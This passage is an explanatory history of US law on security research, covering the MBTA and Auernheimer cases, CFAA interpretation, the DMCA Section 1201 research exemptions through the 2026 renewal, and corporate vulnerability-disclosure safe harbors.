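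The MBTA's complaint about timing was reasonable. Its lawyer pointed out that Anderson had proposed the talk to DEF CON in May, more than two months before anyone approached the agency. The August 4 meeting left six days before the talk, too little time to repair a city's fare machines. The lawyer also claimed that people had used cloned tickets to ride illegally. Anderson said the students had never ridden for free, and O'Toole observed that fare theft would be a matter for state law unless it also violated the CFAA. In the students' favor, they had withheld the checksum method and given the MBTA a 30-page analysis.

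O'Toole did not need to decide whether the First Amendment protected the talk. Matwyshyn (2013), in *Hacking Speech*, explains that the Supreme Court had never ruled on factual speech that criminals can use, and that lower courts had reached different results. One refused to protect a contract-killing manual whose publisher had conceded that he intended criminals to use it. Another protected a magazine that described a dangerous sexual practice and warned readers not to try it. Matwyshyn proposes that courts consider the speaker's goal, the reputation of the forum, how scarce the information is, and what the speaker did to reduce the risk. The last factor would have favored the Boston students, but their advertisement would have made their goal harder to defend.

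### The AT&T email addresses

When Apple introduced the iPad in 2010, customers who wanted a cellular connection had to register with AT&T. To save them some typing, AT&T programmed its website to recognize each iPad by its ICC-ID, the 19- or 20-digit number of its SIM card, and to fill in the owner's email address on the login page. The number was part of the page's web address. Chagares (2014), in *United States v. Auernheimer*, describes how two men turned this into a list of customers:

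1. Daniel Spitler, who had bought an iPad SIM card but no iPad, found the registration address in Apple's software.
2. AT&T's server accepted only iPad browsers, so Spitler changed the label that his browser sent to identify itself.
3. He changed one digit of the ICC-ID in the web address, and a stranger's email address appeared.
4. He wrote a program, the "account slurper", to try one number after another and save every address that came back. Andrew Auernheimer, an acquaintance from internet chat rooms, helped him refine it.

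Between June 5 and June 8, the program collected 114,000 email addresses. It did not obtain the passwords required to access customers' accounts. While the program was running, Auernheimer emailed journalists about the flaw. Some of them contacted AT&T, which fixed the flaw immediately. Auernheimer gave the full list to a reporter at Gawker, a news website, which named some of the customers but published only a few addresses, with parts blacked out.

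A grand jury in New Jersey indicted Auernheimer for identity fraud and for conspiring to violate the CFAA. Prosecutors charged the CFAA count as a felony instead of a misdemeanor, which raised the maximum sentence from one year to five. They argued that the access had furthered a crime under New Jersey law, which punishes people who access a computer without authorization and then disclose data from it. The disclosure in this case was giving the list to a journalist. The defense argued on appeal that any violation was only a misdemeanor.

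A jury convicted Auernheimer on both counts in 2012. In March 2013 the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him and Spitler to pay AT&T $73,000, according to TechZone360's *Andrew Auernheimer Sentenced Following Role in AT&T iPad Security Exploitation* (2013).

Auernheimer was a poor representative for security researchers. He called himself an internet troll, according to the Benton Foundation's *Appeals Court Overturns Conviction of AT&T Hacker Known as 'Weev'*. He and Spitler operated as "Goatse Security", named after an obscene picture. A handful of addresses would have proved the flaw, but the pair took 114,000. AT&T learned of the flaw from journalists rather than from them. Giving a reporter the complete list also exposed the customers' information to one more person, when a redacted sample might have supported the story.

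Researchers feared the precedent anyway, because the theory of unauthorized access did not depend on any of this. A careful tester who changed a number in a web address, saw someone else's record and stopped would have accessed the same server in the same way. Changing the browser's label is also a routine step in testing websites. A group of security experts warned the appeals court that the trial court's rule would prevent legitimate researchers from doing their jobs. Some researchers later reported abandoning projects over legal risk. Good faith was not a defense under the CFAA, though it might have persuaded a prosecutor not to charge or a judge to give a lighter sentence.

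On April 11, 2014, the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, threw out Auernheimer's conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The Constitution requires a crime to be tried where it was committed. Judge Michael Chagares identified two acts in the CFAA offense, accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information. Spitler had been in San Francisco, Auernheimer in Arkansas, and the servers in Dallas and Atlanta. The trial judge had relied on the fact that about 4,500 of the addresses belonged to New Jersey residents, but nobody had accessed a computer, obtained data or disclosed it there. Auernheimer left prison the same day, according to the ABA Journal's *3rd Circuit frees email hacker 'weev'*.

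EFF, which helped represent Auernheimer, hoped the ruling would reassure researchers, but it gave them little to rely on. The court expressly left the other issues undecided, including whether a person needs permission to visit a page that a company has failed to protect. In a footnote about New Jersey's law, Chagares remarked that no evidence at trial showed the program breaching a password or similar barrier. Some lawyers took this as a sign that the court would read the CFAA the same way, as in *Third Circuit Signals Pro-Defendant Interpretation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2014), but such a remark does not bind later courts.

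### Whether breaking a website's terms is a crime

AT&T had not protected the email addresses with a password, so the charge against Auernheimer depended on whether access could be illegal solely because the company did not want it. A related question was whether breaking a company's terms of service made access unauthorized. Many terms forbid testing or automated collection, so if it did, a company could decide which research was a federal crime by changing its terms.

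Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles had tried this theory in *United States v. Drew*, which had nothing to do with security. Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, was part of a group that created a MySpace profile for a fictitious boy and used it to contact Megan Meier, a 13-year-old girl. Megan later killed herself. MySpace's terms prohibited false information, so prosecutors argued that Drew had accessed its computers without authorization, or beyond it, to inflict emotional distress. In 2008 a jury rejected the felony charges but convicted Drew of misdemeanors.

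Judge George Wu overturned Lori Drew's conviction in August 2009. He accepted that the CFAA's wording was broad enough to cover an intentional breach of a website's terms. But a criminal law must make clear what it forbids, and Wu concluded that the government's theory would make the CFAA unconstitutionally vague, as the Digital Media Law Project's *Judge Issues Opinion Overturning Lori Drew's Conviction* explains. Goldman, in *Lori Drew Criminal Case Ends With a Whimper*, agreed with the result because the theory would have made a website's loosely drafted rules part of criminal law. However, the opinion came from a single trial judge and did not directly affect civil suits.

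An appeals court considered a similar question in *United States v. Nosal*. David Nosal left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded former colleagues to help start a competing business. They used their own logins to download names and contact details from a confidential database and passed the information to Nosal. Korn/Ferry allowed them to use the database but prohibited them from disclosing its contents. Prosecutors charged Nosal with helping them exceed their authorized access.

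In 2012 an eleven-judge Ninth Circuit panel ruled nine to two for Nosal on these charges. The majority held that a person exceeds authorized access by getting information that is off limits to them, not by misusing information they are allowed to get. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people could be criminals for reading sports news at work against company policy or lying about themselves on dating sites. The Ninth Circuit later applied the rule to a police officer who had abused his access to government databases, even though the government argued that state and federal laws, not just an employer's policy, prohibited what he did. *Case o' The Week* (2015), a blog on the court's criminal cases, concludes from that decision that the CFAA is an anti-hacking law, not a general law against computer crimes.

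The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits had read the law more broadly, upholding convictions of employees who looked up records at work for forbidden purposes, while the Fourth sided with the Ninth later in 2012. Researchers who broke a website's rules could therefore face different law in Houston and San Francisco. The split also made the venue ruling in Auernheimer's case less reassuring. Prosecutors never brought the case again, but if they had done so in Dallas or Atlanta, where AT&T's servers were, the Fifth or Eleventh Circuit's broader reading would have applied.

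The narrower reading also had limits. Nosal was still tried on other CFAA charges, for continuing to use Korn/Ferry's database with a current employee's password after the company revoked access for him and two colleagues, who kept using it too. A jury convicted him, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in 2016. It held that authorization had to come from Korn/Ferry, not from the employee who shared the password. A researcher who borrows a customer's login after the company has refused access could face the same argument.

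### Aaron Swartz and Aaron's Law

A case about downloading academic articles, not security research, brought the dispute to Congress. Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist for free access to information, used MIT's network in 2010 and 2011 to download millions of articles from JSTOR, a subscription archive. When JSTOR and MIT blocked the downloads, he changed his computer's network addresses to get around the blocks, and he eventually connected a laptop directly to the network in a wiring closet. Federal prosecutors charged him with 13 felony counts of wire fraud and CFAA violations. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before the trial.

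Aaron Swartz's death caused widespread anger at the prosecutors and at the CFAA's penalties. In June 2013 Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced Aaron's Law, which would have removed the phrase "exceeds authorized access" from the CFAA. Prosecutors would have had to show that a person obtained information by knowingly circumventing a technical or physical measure designed to keep unauthorized people out, so breaking terms of service would no longer have been enough. The bill would also have made it harder to turn a misdemeanor into a felony by adding overlapping charges, as prosecutors had done with Auernheimer.

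Aaron's Law would have given a strong defense to people who collect data from unprotected pages. It would have done less for those who test whether a barrier works, because they often have to get past it, and the bill contained no exception for security research. It might not have protected Swartz either, given how he avoided the blocks. Lofgren and Wyden reintroduced it in 2015, but neither version reached a vote. The circuits remained split until the Supreme Court adopted a narrower reading in 2021.

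## The copyright exemption for security research, 2006 to 2026

Congress never passed Aaron's Law, but it had already created a way to make exceptions to copyright law without new legislation. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can lift the ban on circumvention for particular uses of particular works. Security researchers won their first exemption in 2006, for music CDs only. Since 2018, they have been allowed to unlock the software on almost any device they lawfully acquire, as long as the work meets a definition of good-faith research.

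### How the triennial rulemaking works

The first draft of Section 1201 simply banned circumvention. As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2006) recounts, critics feared that copyright owners would lock up material that people had a right to use for education and scholarship. Congress therefore added the rulemaking as a "fail-safe". The current round opened in June 2026 and will finish in the autumn of 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) sets out the steps:

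1. Anyone may file a petition. It briefly describes the works, the devices or services that hold them, who wants access, why they want it, and what stops them.
2. The Office groups the petitions into proposed classes of works and publishes them for comment.
3. Supporters submit their full evidence, opponents answer, and supporters reply. Nobody may introduce new evidence in the last round.
4. The Office holds online hearings on points that remain unclear, and may send written questions afterward.
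5. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The Register then recommends which exemptions to grant and how to word them.
6. The Librarian adopts a final rule, and its exemptions expire after three years.

The statute allows exemptions only for a "particular class" of works, which used to be an obstacle for researchers. A class must start from one of copyright law's categories, such as sound recordings or audiovisual works. Before 2006 the Register narrowed those categories mainly by features of the works themselves, so an exemption written for one group applied to everyone. In 2006 film professors asked to copy clips from encrypted DVDs for their classes, and copyright owners objected that many other people would benefit. The Register responded by defining the class partly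 by who was using the works and for what purpose. Security researchers need to open many kinds of software for one purpose, so their current broad exemption would have been hard to write under the old approach.

Petitioners must prove that the ban itself is more likely than not to harm lawful uses of the works during the next three years. Under the 2006 rule, "mere inconveniences" and isolated cases were not enough. Petitioners must also show that the use does not infringe copyright, which can take detailed argument. In the round that ended in 2010, for example, EFF sought permission to "jailbreak" phones, or remove the restrictions on what apps they can run. Apple replied that changing the iPhone's software was infringement. The U.S. Copyright Office considered it fair use, partly because a typical jailbreak changed fewer than 50 bytes out of more than 8 million, on a phone that the user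 owned.

The Register and the Librarian then consider five factors:

- how available the copyrighted works are for use
- how available they are for nonprofit archiving, preservation and education
- how the ban affects criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research
- how circumvention would affect the works' market or value
- anything else that the Librarian considers appropriate

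The third factor favors security researchers, and the fourth gives copyright owners their best argument against them. The fifth can settle a close case. In 2010, the Office considered whether people could unlock phones to switch networks and found that the first four factors favored neither side. It recommended the exemption because the locks existed mainly to keep customers with their carriers, not to protect copyright. A manufacturer's case has a similar weakness if it opposes security research because of its reputation or because attackers might use the results.

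NTIA's advice does not bind the Register. In 2010, NTIA opposed the jailbreaking exemption, arguing that phone makers might lose the chance to recover their development costs, but the Register recommended the exemption anyway.

### Compact discs and video games

The Sony BMG affair led to the 2006 exemption. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, it covered sound recordings, and any accompanying video, on CDs whose copy protection created or exploited security flaws in personal computers. Researchers had to have bought the disc lawfully and be acting solely to test, investigate or correct those flaws in good faith.

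Copyright owners had argued that the permanent exception for security testing already allowed this work. The Register was not sure it did, and treated the doubt as a reason to grant the exemption. But the exemption took effect on November 27, 2006, a year after Sony BMG recalled the discs, and covered little beyond a repeat of the same incident. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out that it excluded DVDs and even software sold on CDs. A researcher who found the same kind of hidden program in a computer game would have had to file a new petition and wait for the next round.

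In the next round, researchers asked for an exemption for all literary works, sound recordings and audiovisual works usable on a personal computer, if the copy protection created or exploited security flaws. As a fallback, they asked for an exemption for video games alone. They had good evidence for games, because the SafeDisc copy-protection system relied on a driver that shipped with Windows, and attackers had exploited a flaw in that driver in 2007. The Register found too little evidence for the wider class and recommended only the exemption for games.

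The video game exemption, which took effect in July 2010, added two conditions. Researchers had to use their findings primarily to improve the security of a computer's owner or operator, and handle them in a way that did not help people infringe copyright or break other laws. The CD exemption ended at the same time, but few people still needed it because record companies had largely stopped putting copy protection on CDs.

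The Librarian's 2012 rule contained no security research exemption. At the time, supporters of an existing exemption had to prove their case from scratch every three years. For the next three years, researchers could rely only on the permanent exceptions, which still had the gaps that the Sony BMG case had exposed.

### The general grant of 2015

By 2014 cars, insulin pumps and door locks all contained software, and researchers stopped asking for exemptions one type of media at a time. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) say they were among the academics who first proposed a general exemption. Others filed separate requests for vehicles and for medical devices.

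In July 2015, while the Copyright Office was considering the exemption requests, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee that a *Wired* reporter was driving on a highway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Supporters of an exemption saw the hack as proof that outsiders could find dangerous flaws that a manufacturer had missed. But opponents feared that researchers would test attacks on public roads, as Miller and Valasek had done.

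General Motors and carmakers' trade groups argued that published flaws could help attackers before anyone had repaired the cars. AdvaMed, a trade group for medical device makers, raised similar concerns about patients. Federal agencies disagreed. NTIA supported the researchers and thought that safety and environmental questions belonged with the agencies that regulate cars and medical devices, not in a copyright proceeding. The Environmental Protection Agency worried that access to vehicle software would help people defeat emissions controls. Two months after writing to the Copyright Office, it announced that Volkswagen had programmed its cars to cheat on emissions tests. Outside researchers had detected the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, not by reading the code, but the scandal still weakened the argument that only manufacturers should be able to examine their software.

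The Librarian granted a general exemption in October 2015, with restrictions that reflected these objections. It covered computer programs on three kinds of lawfully acquired machines:

- devices designed primarily for individual consumers, and voting machines
- motorized land vehicles
- medical implants and the personal monitors that go with them, if no patient was using them or ever would

The research had to take place in a "controlled environment" designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, so a test on a highway would not have qualified. The circumvention also could not violate any other law, including the CFAA. The rule did not require researchers to tell manufacturers about flaws before publishing, although opponents had wanted it to.

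Researchers could not use the exemption for its first 12 months, except to study voting machines. IP Intelligence Report's *The Give and Take of the 2015 Library of Congress Sec 1201* (2015) explains that the delay gave other government agencies time to review the exemption. Since an exemption lasts only three years, researchers who wanted to study cars or pacemakers lost a third of that time, after already waiting a year for the decision.

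The exemption affected voting machine research more quickly. In 2017 DEF CON opened its Voting Village, where any attendee could examine voting equipment. Blaze and Bellovin credit the exemption with protecting the event's organizers and participants from Section 1201 lawsuits. They report that participants have developed working attacks on several systems then in use in the United States.

### Fewer restrictions in 2018 and 2021

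Researchers returned in the next round to ask the Office to remove the limits. Felten and Halderman, among others, wanted it to drop the list of devices, which left out hospital equipment, building controls and industrial machinery. They also argued that "controlled environment" was unclear. It might require only sensible precautions, or it might confine all research to a laboratory, where some flaws in networked systems never appear.

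Voting-machine vendors opposed the changes, arguing that wider testing could put election systems at risk. BSA, a trade group for software companies, also objected. The Justice Department's computer crime section, whose prosecutors enforce the CFAA, supported many of the changes and pointed out that Section 1201 was not the main legal protection against malicious tampering. NTIA also supported a broader exemption.

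The 2018 rule dropped the list of devices and the word "controlled", so the testing environment only had to be designed to avoid harm. It also let researchers circumvent access controls on computers and networks they had not acquired, if the owner or operator gave permission. A consultant working for a hospital could therefore test the hospital's equipment without the manufacturer's approval. The exemption still did not allow anyone to break into a manufacturer's servers without permission.

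The Office kept the condition that the circumvention must not violate any other law, so a researcher who violated another law in the process could also lose the copyright exemption. Suppose a researcher unlocked the software on a camera they had bought, and in doing so sent a command to the manufacturer's server that a court considered unauthorized access. The researcher would have faced a CFAA claim and might also have owed up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, even if nobody had copied the software. Courts still disagreed about what the CFAA prohibited, so a researcher could not always know beforehand whether the exemption applied.

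The 2021 rule removed that condition, again with the Justice Department's support, and added a warning that exempt research may still create liability under other laws, including the CFAA. The researcher with the camera would still face a CFAA claim, but no longer a copyright claim as well.

The exemption was no longer controversial by 2024, when nobody opposed its renewal and one group of security and policy professionals wrote in support (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). The Librarian of Congress renewed the text unchanged but refused a separate proposal to exempt AI security research (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

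| Rule | What a researcher could unlock | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Music CDs whose copy protection endangered personal computers | Lawfully purchased discs; no DVDs or software |
| 2010 | Video games on personal computers whose protection could be tested for flaws | Findings used primarily to improve the security of a computer's owner or operator |
| 2012 | Nothing beyond the permanent exceptions | No temporary security research exemption |
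| 2015 | Voting machines immediately; other consumer devices, land vehicles and unused medical implants after 12 months | Controlled environment; no violation of any other law |
| 2018 | Any lawfully acquired device; other computers and networks with the owner's or operator's permission | Environment designed to avoid harm; no violation of any other law |
| 2021 | Same as 2018 | Environment designed to avoid harm; violating another law no longer removes the exemption |
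| 2024 | Same as 2021 | Same as 2021; expires in October 2027 |

### What counts as good-faith research

The current definition of good-faith security research has four parts. A researcher must access the program solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. They must work in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. They must use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of the class of devices the program runs on, or of the people who use those devices. They must not use or keep the information in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

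The third part matters most for researchers who publish, because the current definition treats warning the public about a dangerous product as a legitimate purpose. Felten and Halderman had a weaker claim to the permanent exception for security testing because they wanted to warn everyone who had bought the Sony BMG discs. Unlike the encryption research exception, the exemption also does not depend on credentials, so a hobbyist who buys a smart lock and takes it apart can qualify.

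Some of the wording leaves room for argument. "Solely" applies to the reason for accessing the program, and a company might claim that a consultant seeking publicity or an academic seeking a publication had another reason. The looser word "primarily" applies to what the researcher does with the findings. A researcher with a test plan, a spare device and a record of reporting flaws would have a strong case under either word. Someone who sold the flaw to the highest bidder would find it harder to show that they had used the information mainly to make the device safer.

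### Apple v. Corellium and the tools gap

The Librarian can exempt only the act of circumventing an access control. The U.S. Copyright Office (2021) explains in its final rule that exemptions do not affect other parts of Section 1201, and the statute gives the Librarian no power to grant exemptions from the bans on supplying circumvention tools. A researcher may therefore be allowed to unlock a device even though the company that sells them the tool is breaking the law.

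Apple used this part of the law against Corellium, a Florida company that sells virtual iPhones. Corellium's service runs Apple's iOS operating system on ordinary servers, where a tester can pause the virtual phone, inspect its memory, make changes and start again. This is much harder on a physical iPhone. Apple sued in 2019 for copyright infringement and later added a claim that Corellium was supplying technology to get around the measures that keep iOS on Apple's own hardware.

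In December 2020 a federal judge in Florida ruled that Corellium's copying of iOS was fair use, largely because the product helped people do security research. The judge let Apple's Section 1201 claim continue because fair use was not a defense to the charge of supplying circumvention tools. The companies settled that claim in August 2021, shortly before trial. Apple appealed the fair use ruling, and in 2023 the Eleventh Circuit largely upheld it but sent some narrower copyright questions back to the trial court. The companies settled the rest of the case later that year.

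No court decided whether selling virtual iPhones to researchers violates the ban on circumvention tools. Corellium had persuaded a court that its product served a lawful and useful purpose, but it still had to prepare for a trial over whether it could supply that product, which might have led a smaller company to give up.

Apple complained that Corellium did not limit its sales to people who would report flaws to Apple. Exempting tools is difficult because an exemption for circumvention can depend on the purpose of the person doing it, but a seller cannot be certain what every buyer will do. A spyware company could use virtual phones to find the same flaw as an academic.

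Security companies reply that a ban on tools makes the right to do research much less useful. In a letter that disclose.io published as *Make DMCA About Copyright Again*, 23 companies and organizations, including EFF, McAfee and HackerOne, called it unrealistic and risky to expect every researcher to build their own testing technology. They also warned that a researcher who needs the software vendor's permission to use a third-party tool is no longer independent of that vendor. Few useful products could meet the sole-purpose test in the permanent exception for security testing, because the functions that expose a flaw often have other uses. The signatories asked legislators to change the law, which is the only complete remedy because the Librarian's powers are limited. They also asked companies and prosecutors to stop using Section 1201 against research tools unnecessarily.

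### Green v. Department of Justice

Researchers have also asked the courts to strike down Section 1201. In July 2016 EFF sued the government on behalf of Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, an engineer known as "bunnie". Green wanted to investigate the security of various devices and publish a book explaining how to get around their protections. Huang wanted to sell a device and its code that would bypass the encryption on high-definition video signals in order to save and edit the video.

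They argued that the law violated the First Amendment because it stopped people from accessing material they needed for lawful speech and from publishing code. They also argued that the rulemaking was a licensing system for speech, because it made people ask the Librarian for permission every three years and gave the Librarian too much discretion.

The trial judge dismissed most of the challenge in 2019 but allowed the two men to argue that the law was unconstitutional as it applied to them. They then asked for an order protecting their projects while the case continued. The judge refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in December 2022. By then the government had conceded that Green's book would not violate the law, so he did not need protection from it. Huang lost because the court considered that Section 1201 regulates what computer code does rather than what it expresses. Such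 a law can be constitutional if it serves an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and the court thought preventing piracy was an important interest.

The case returned to the D.C. Circuit on the broader argument that the law was invalid for everyone, which the court also rejected in August 2024. Green and Huang had not shown, as they needed to, that Section 1201 restricted a substantial amount of protected speech compared with its many lawful applications, such as stopping people from breaking into streaming services without paying. The court also rejected the argument that the rulemaking was a licensing system for speech, because the Librarian decides whether people may bypass locks on a class of works and does not review what they intend to say.

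As in Felten's lawsuit 20 years earlier, the government's assurance to Green removed the need for a ruling. Green personally gained more than Felten had, because he also had an exemption for much of his research. But the decisions make it unlikely that courts will strike down the tools ban on First Amendment grounds, at least in cases like Huang's.

### Other laws and the three-year limit

The exemption is a defense to only one claim, so a company can still sue for breach of a license agreement, ordinary copyright infringement or unauthorized access under the CFAA. The 2024 text describes the exemption as "not a safe harbor" from liability under other laws.

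An exemption also expires unless someone asks to renew it. In 2021 the Librarian allowed people with physical disabilities to bypass locks on video games to use other controllers. Nobody petitioned to renew that exemption in the 2024 round, and it was the only one the Register did not recommend renewing.

Renewal has become much easier since the Office introduced a streamlined process in the 2018 round. A petitioner fills in a form, explains in a paragraph or two why people still need the exemption, and swears that no important facts or law have changed. The Office then relies on the evidence from earlier rounds. One person can keep an exemption in force this way. Michael Weinberg, who has repeatedly petitioned to let 3D printer owners use other companies' materials, filed again in August 2026. In October, he reported in *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)* that nobody had objected and the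 Office intended to renew the exemption.

The shortcut is available only if there is no "meaningful opposition". An opponent has to produce evidence, not just speculation, that the earlier record is no longer reliable, such as a new court decision, a technical change or a new business model that affects the market for the works. If the Office finds the opposition meaningful, the exemption goes back through the full process, and its supporters must build a fresh record.

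### The 2026 renewal

Blaze and Bellovin petitioned in August 2026 to renew the security research exemption. They stated under penalty of perjury that in the previous three years copyright holders had threatened one of them with litigation over voting-system research. They also knew of software makers that had threatened journalists who reported on security research. Michael Specter, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who tests voting machines, phones and home routers, described similar continuing threats in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026). He noted that the federal government's cybersecurity agency had published guidance in July to help software makers work with outside researchers.

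The petitions name no company that made a threat, and petitioners have a reason to stress the need for renewal. Still, the petitions suggest that the exemption has not stopped companies from threatening people whose research it may well protect. The exemption may be useful mainly for responding to threats, since a researcher's lawyer can now cite a specific regulation when a company invokes Section 1201.

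On October 28, 2026, the Office announced that the Register intends to recommend readopting every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) confirms that the security research exemption is on course for renewal. If the Librarian agrees, it will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The current exemption remains in force until the new rule replaces it.

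An established exemption can lose its easy renewal, as the medical device exemption did. AdvaMed, the manufacturer Philips and a group of entertainment trade associations opposed its renewal. AdvaMed submitted sworn statements from device executives and argued that manufacturers license their diagnostic software and service manuals separately from the software that runs a machine, and protect them with different locks. The Office decided that this evidence might cast doubt on the earlier record. The repair companies therefore had to prove their case again, even though the D.C. Circuit had rejected an industry challenge to the same exemption eight weeks before the Office's decision. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* describes that ruling as treating repair as fair use.

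A medical security researcher should not lose anything directly, because the separate security exemption also covers medical devices. But that exemption would not protect a technician who unlocks a scanner only to repair it. The difference could matter in a hospital, where the same person may need to open the same software both to find security flaws and to fix faults.

The U.S. Copyright Office is now taking comments on ten classes, one of which includes the medical repair exemption, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters must file by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. Supporters may then reply until March 22, and public hearings will follow in the spring.

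Congress may also change who makes these decisions. In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office, transfer several powers to the Register, and have the president appoint the Register with the Senate's approval. In an article that Techdirt republished, EFF warned that the bill would make the Office more political and urged the Senate to reject it.

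## Company promises not to sue, 2016 to 2026

A company can give up legal claims that the copyright exemption does not cover, such as unauthorized access and breach of contract. Companies with early programs for reporting flaws often paid for the reports without promising not to sue. Many companies now publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, with rules for how outsiders may test their systems and report flaws. Most of these policies include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules.

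### How a pledge works in law

The CFAA punishes access "without authorization", and the owner of a computer can authorize people to use it. If a company publicly authorizes a certain kind of testing, a researcher who stays within the limits has not committed the offense. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, for example, treats research that follows its bug bounty rules as "authorized" under the CFAA, the DMCA and similar state laws.

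A company's authorization weakens both a civil and a criminal case against a researcher. A promise not to sue without authorization offers less protection, because it binds only the company. Prosecutors don't need the company's consent to bring charges, and they could still argue that the access was unauthorized.

Permission also matters under Section 1201 of the DMCA, because a copyright owner can authorize people to bypass the protections on its own software. GitHub waives any DMCA claim for bypassing the protections on applications in its program. A published policy may also count as the permission that the copyright exemption requires for testing other people's computers.

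A company's terms of service can contradict its promise not to sue. A company might invite testing on one page and prohibit reverse engineering on another, and a researcher who accepted both would be in breach of contract. GitHub therefore waives the conflicting parts of its site policies, but only for research under its bounty program.

A researcher who relied on a published pledge would have a good argument for holding the company to it, because American courts can enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on. The researcher would still have to show that they met its conditions. GitHub's promise covers accidental and good-faith violations of its rules, but the company reserves the sole right to decide which violations qualify.

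### IBM's policy, clause by clause

IBM's short safe harbor policy (2025) contains most of the usual clauses. Its definition of good-faith research closely follows the one in the copyright exemption, but it also requires researchers to avoid harming IBM, as well as individuals and the public. A company could argue that the cost of an emergency repair counts as harm, though that reading would leave many of the most useful reports unprotected.

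The policy lets researchers use an exploit, meaning code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw, only as far as needed to confirm that the flaw exists. They may not use it to copy data out, keep lasting access or move on to other systems. They also may not overload a service, enter offices or trick employees with fake emails. Criminals do all of these things, so a researcher who follows the rules can report a flaw but often cannot find out how far an intruder would get by using it.

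IBM requires researchers to stop, notify it immediately and tell nobody else about the data once they have confirmed a flaw or come across personal, financial or confidential information. Under this rule, Spitler and Auernheimer would have had to stop after the first stranger's email address appeared on AT&T's website.

IBM asks researchers to give it a reasonable amount of time, "as defined by IBM", to fix a flaw before they publish, and recommends that they wait at least 30 days after the fix is public. The policy sets no date after which a researcher may publish even if the flaw is unfixed, so if a fix takes a year, a researcher who follows the policy waits at least a year and 30 days.

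If researchers comply with its policy, IBM treats their research as authorized, waives conflicting terms and promises not to "recommend or pursue legal action". The word "recommend" also covers asking prosecutors to bring a case. Some other companies also protect researchers who try in good faith to comply but make a mistake.

IBM cannot give permission on behalf of other companies. If one of them sues over research that followed IBM's policy, IBM will make it known that the work was authorized, but it does not offer to pay for a lawyer. GitHub expressly refuses to defend or compensate researchers in that situation, but it does more than IBM to prevent lawsuits. Before sharing a report's contents with an affected company, GitHub gets a written commitment that the company will not sue or call the police. It shares the researcher's name only with their written permission.

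IBM also declares that good-faith research is not a data breach, partly for its own benefit. Some privacy laws distinguish authorized from unauthorized access, so a company that has authorized a test may have a better argument that it doesn't need to report the test as a breach, though a regulator could still disagree.

### From bounties to standard terms

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, did not always come with legal protection. Apple started a bounty program in 2016 for invited researchers. Corellium, the virtual iPhone company, reported flaws through the program, according to *Research Threats*, but Apple sued the company in 2019. Corellium claimed that Apple owed it $300,000 in bounties.

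The Chinese drone maker DJI announced a bounty program in August 2017, before it had published full rules. Kevin Finisterre, an American researcher, found access keys that DJI had exposed in public code. The keys opened servers holding customers' flight records and identity documents. DJI confirmed that the program covered its servers and offered him $30,000. It then sent him a contract that, in his view, restricted what he could say without protecting him from a lawsuit, and a letter that raised the CFAA. Finisterre turned down the money and published his account that November in *Why I Walked Away From $30,000 of DJI Bounty Money*.

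DJI responded by calling Finisterre a hacker who had refused standard terms and threatened the company. It said the terms were meant to protect confidential data and allow time for repairs. Those were reasonable aims, given what was on the servers. But DJI presented its conditions only after Finisterre had handed over his report. By then his access had exposed him to a legal claim, and refusing the money would not remove that risk.

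In March 2018, the file storage company Dropbox published a policy saying that it considered research that followed the policy to be authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It promised not to bring claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act over such research, and to speak up for researchers who complied if someone else sued them. It also invited other companies to copy the text.

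A few months later Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programs, and the legal scholar Amit Elazari launched disclose.io, which offers standard wording for such promises. Its template has four essential parts: authorization under anti-hacking laws, protection from circumvention claims, an exemption from conflicting terms of service, and an acknowledgment that the research is in good faith. The project's *draft core terms GLOBAL* also protect people who break the rules by accident while acting in good faith, which matters because a tester can't always predict how an unfamiliar system will respond.

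In September 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies within 180 days. Each agency had to authorize good-faith research and commit not to recommend or pursue legal action over it. Within two years, the policies had to cover every agency system reachable from the internet. IBM's promise closely follows CISA's template for the agencies.

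Private companies remained free to write their own terms, and researchers had to read each policy separately. In November 2022 HackerOne, which hosts bounty programs for other companies, introduced the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a short statement that its customers could adopt. HackerOne (2022) argued that every disclosure policy should include such protection by default. Under the *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, a company authorizes good-faith research, waives conflicting terms, and promises not to sue or report anyone who makes a good-faith effort to follow the program's guidelines. It also promises not to sue researchers for bypassing technical protections on the applications in scope.

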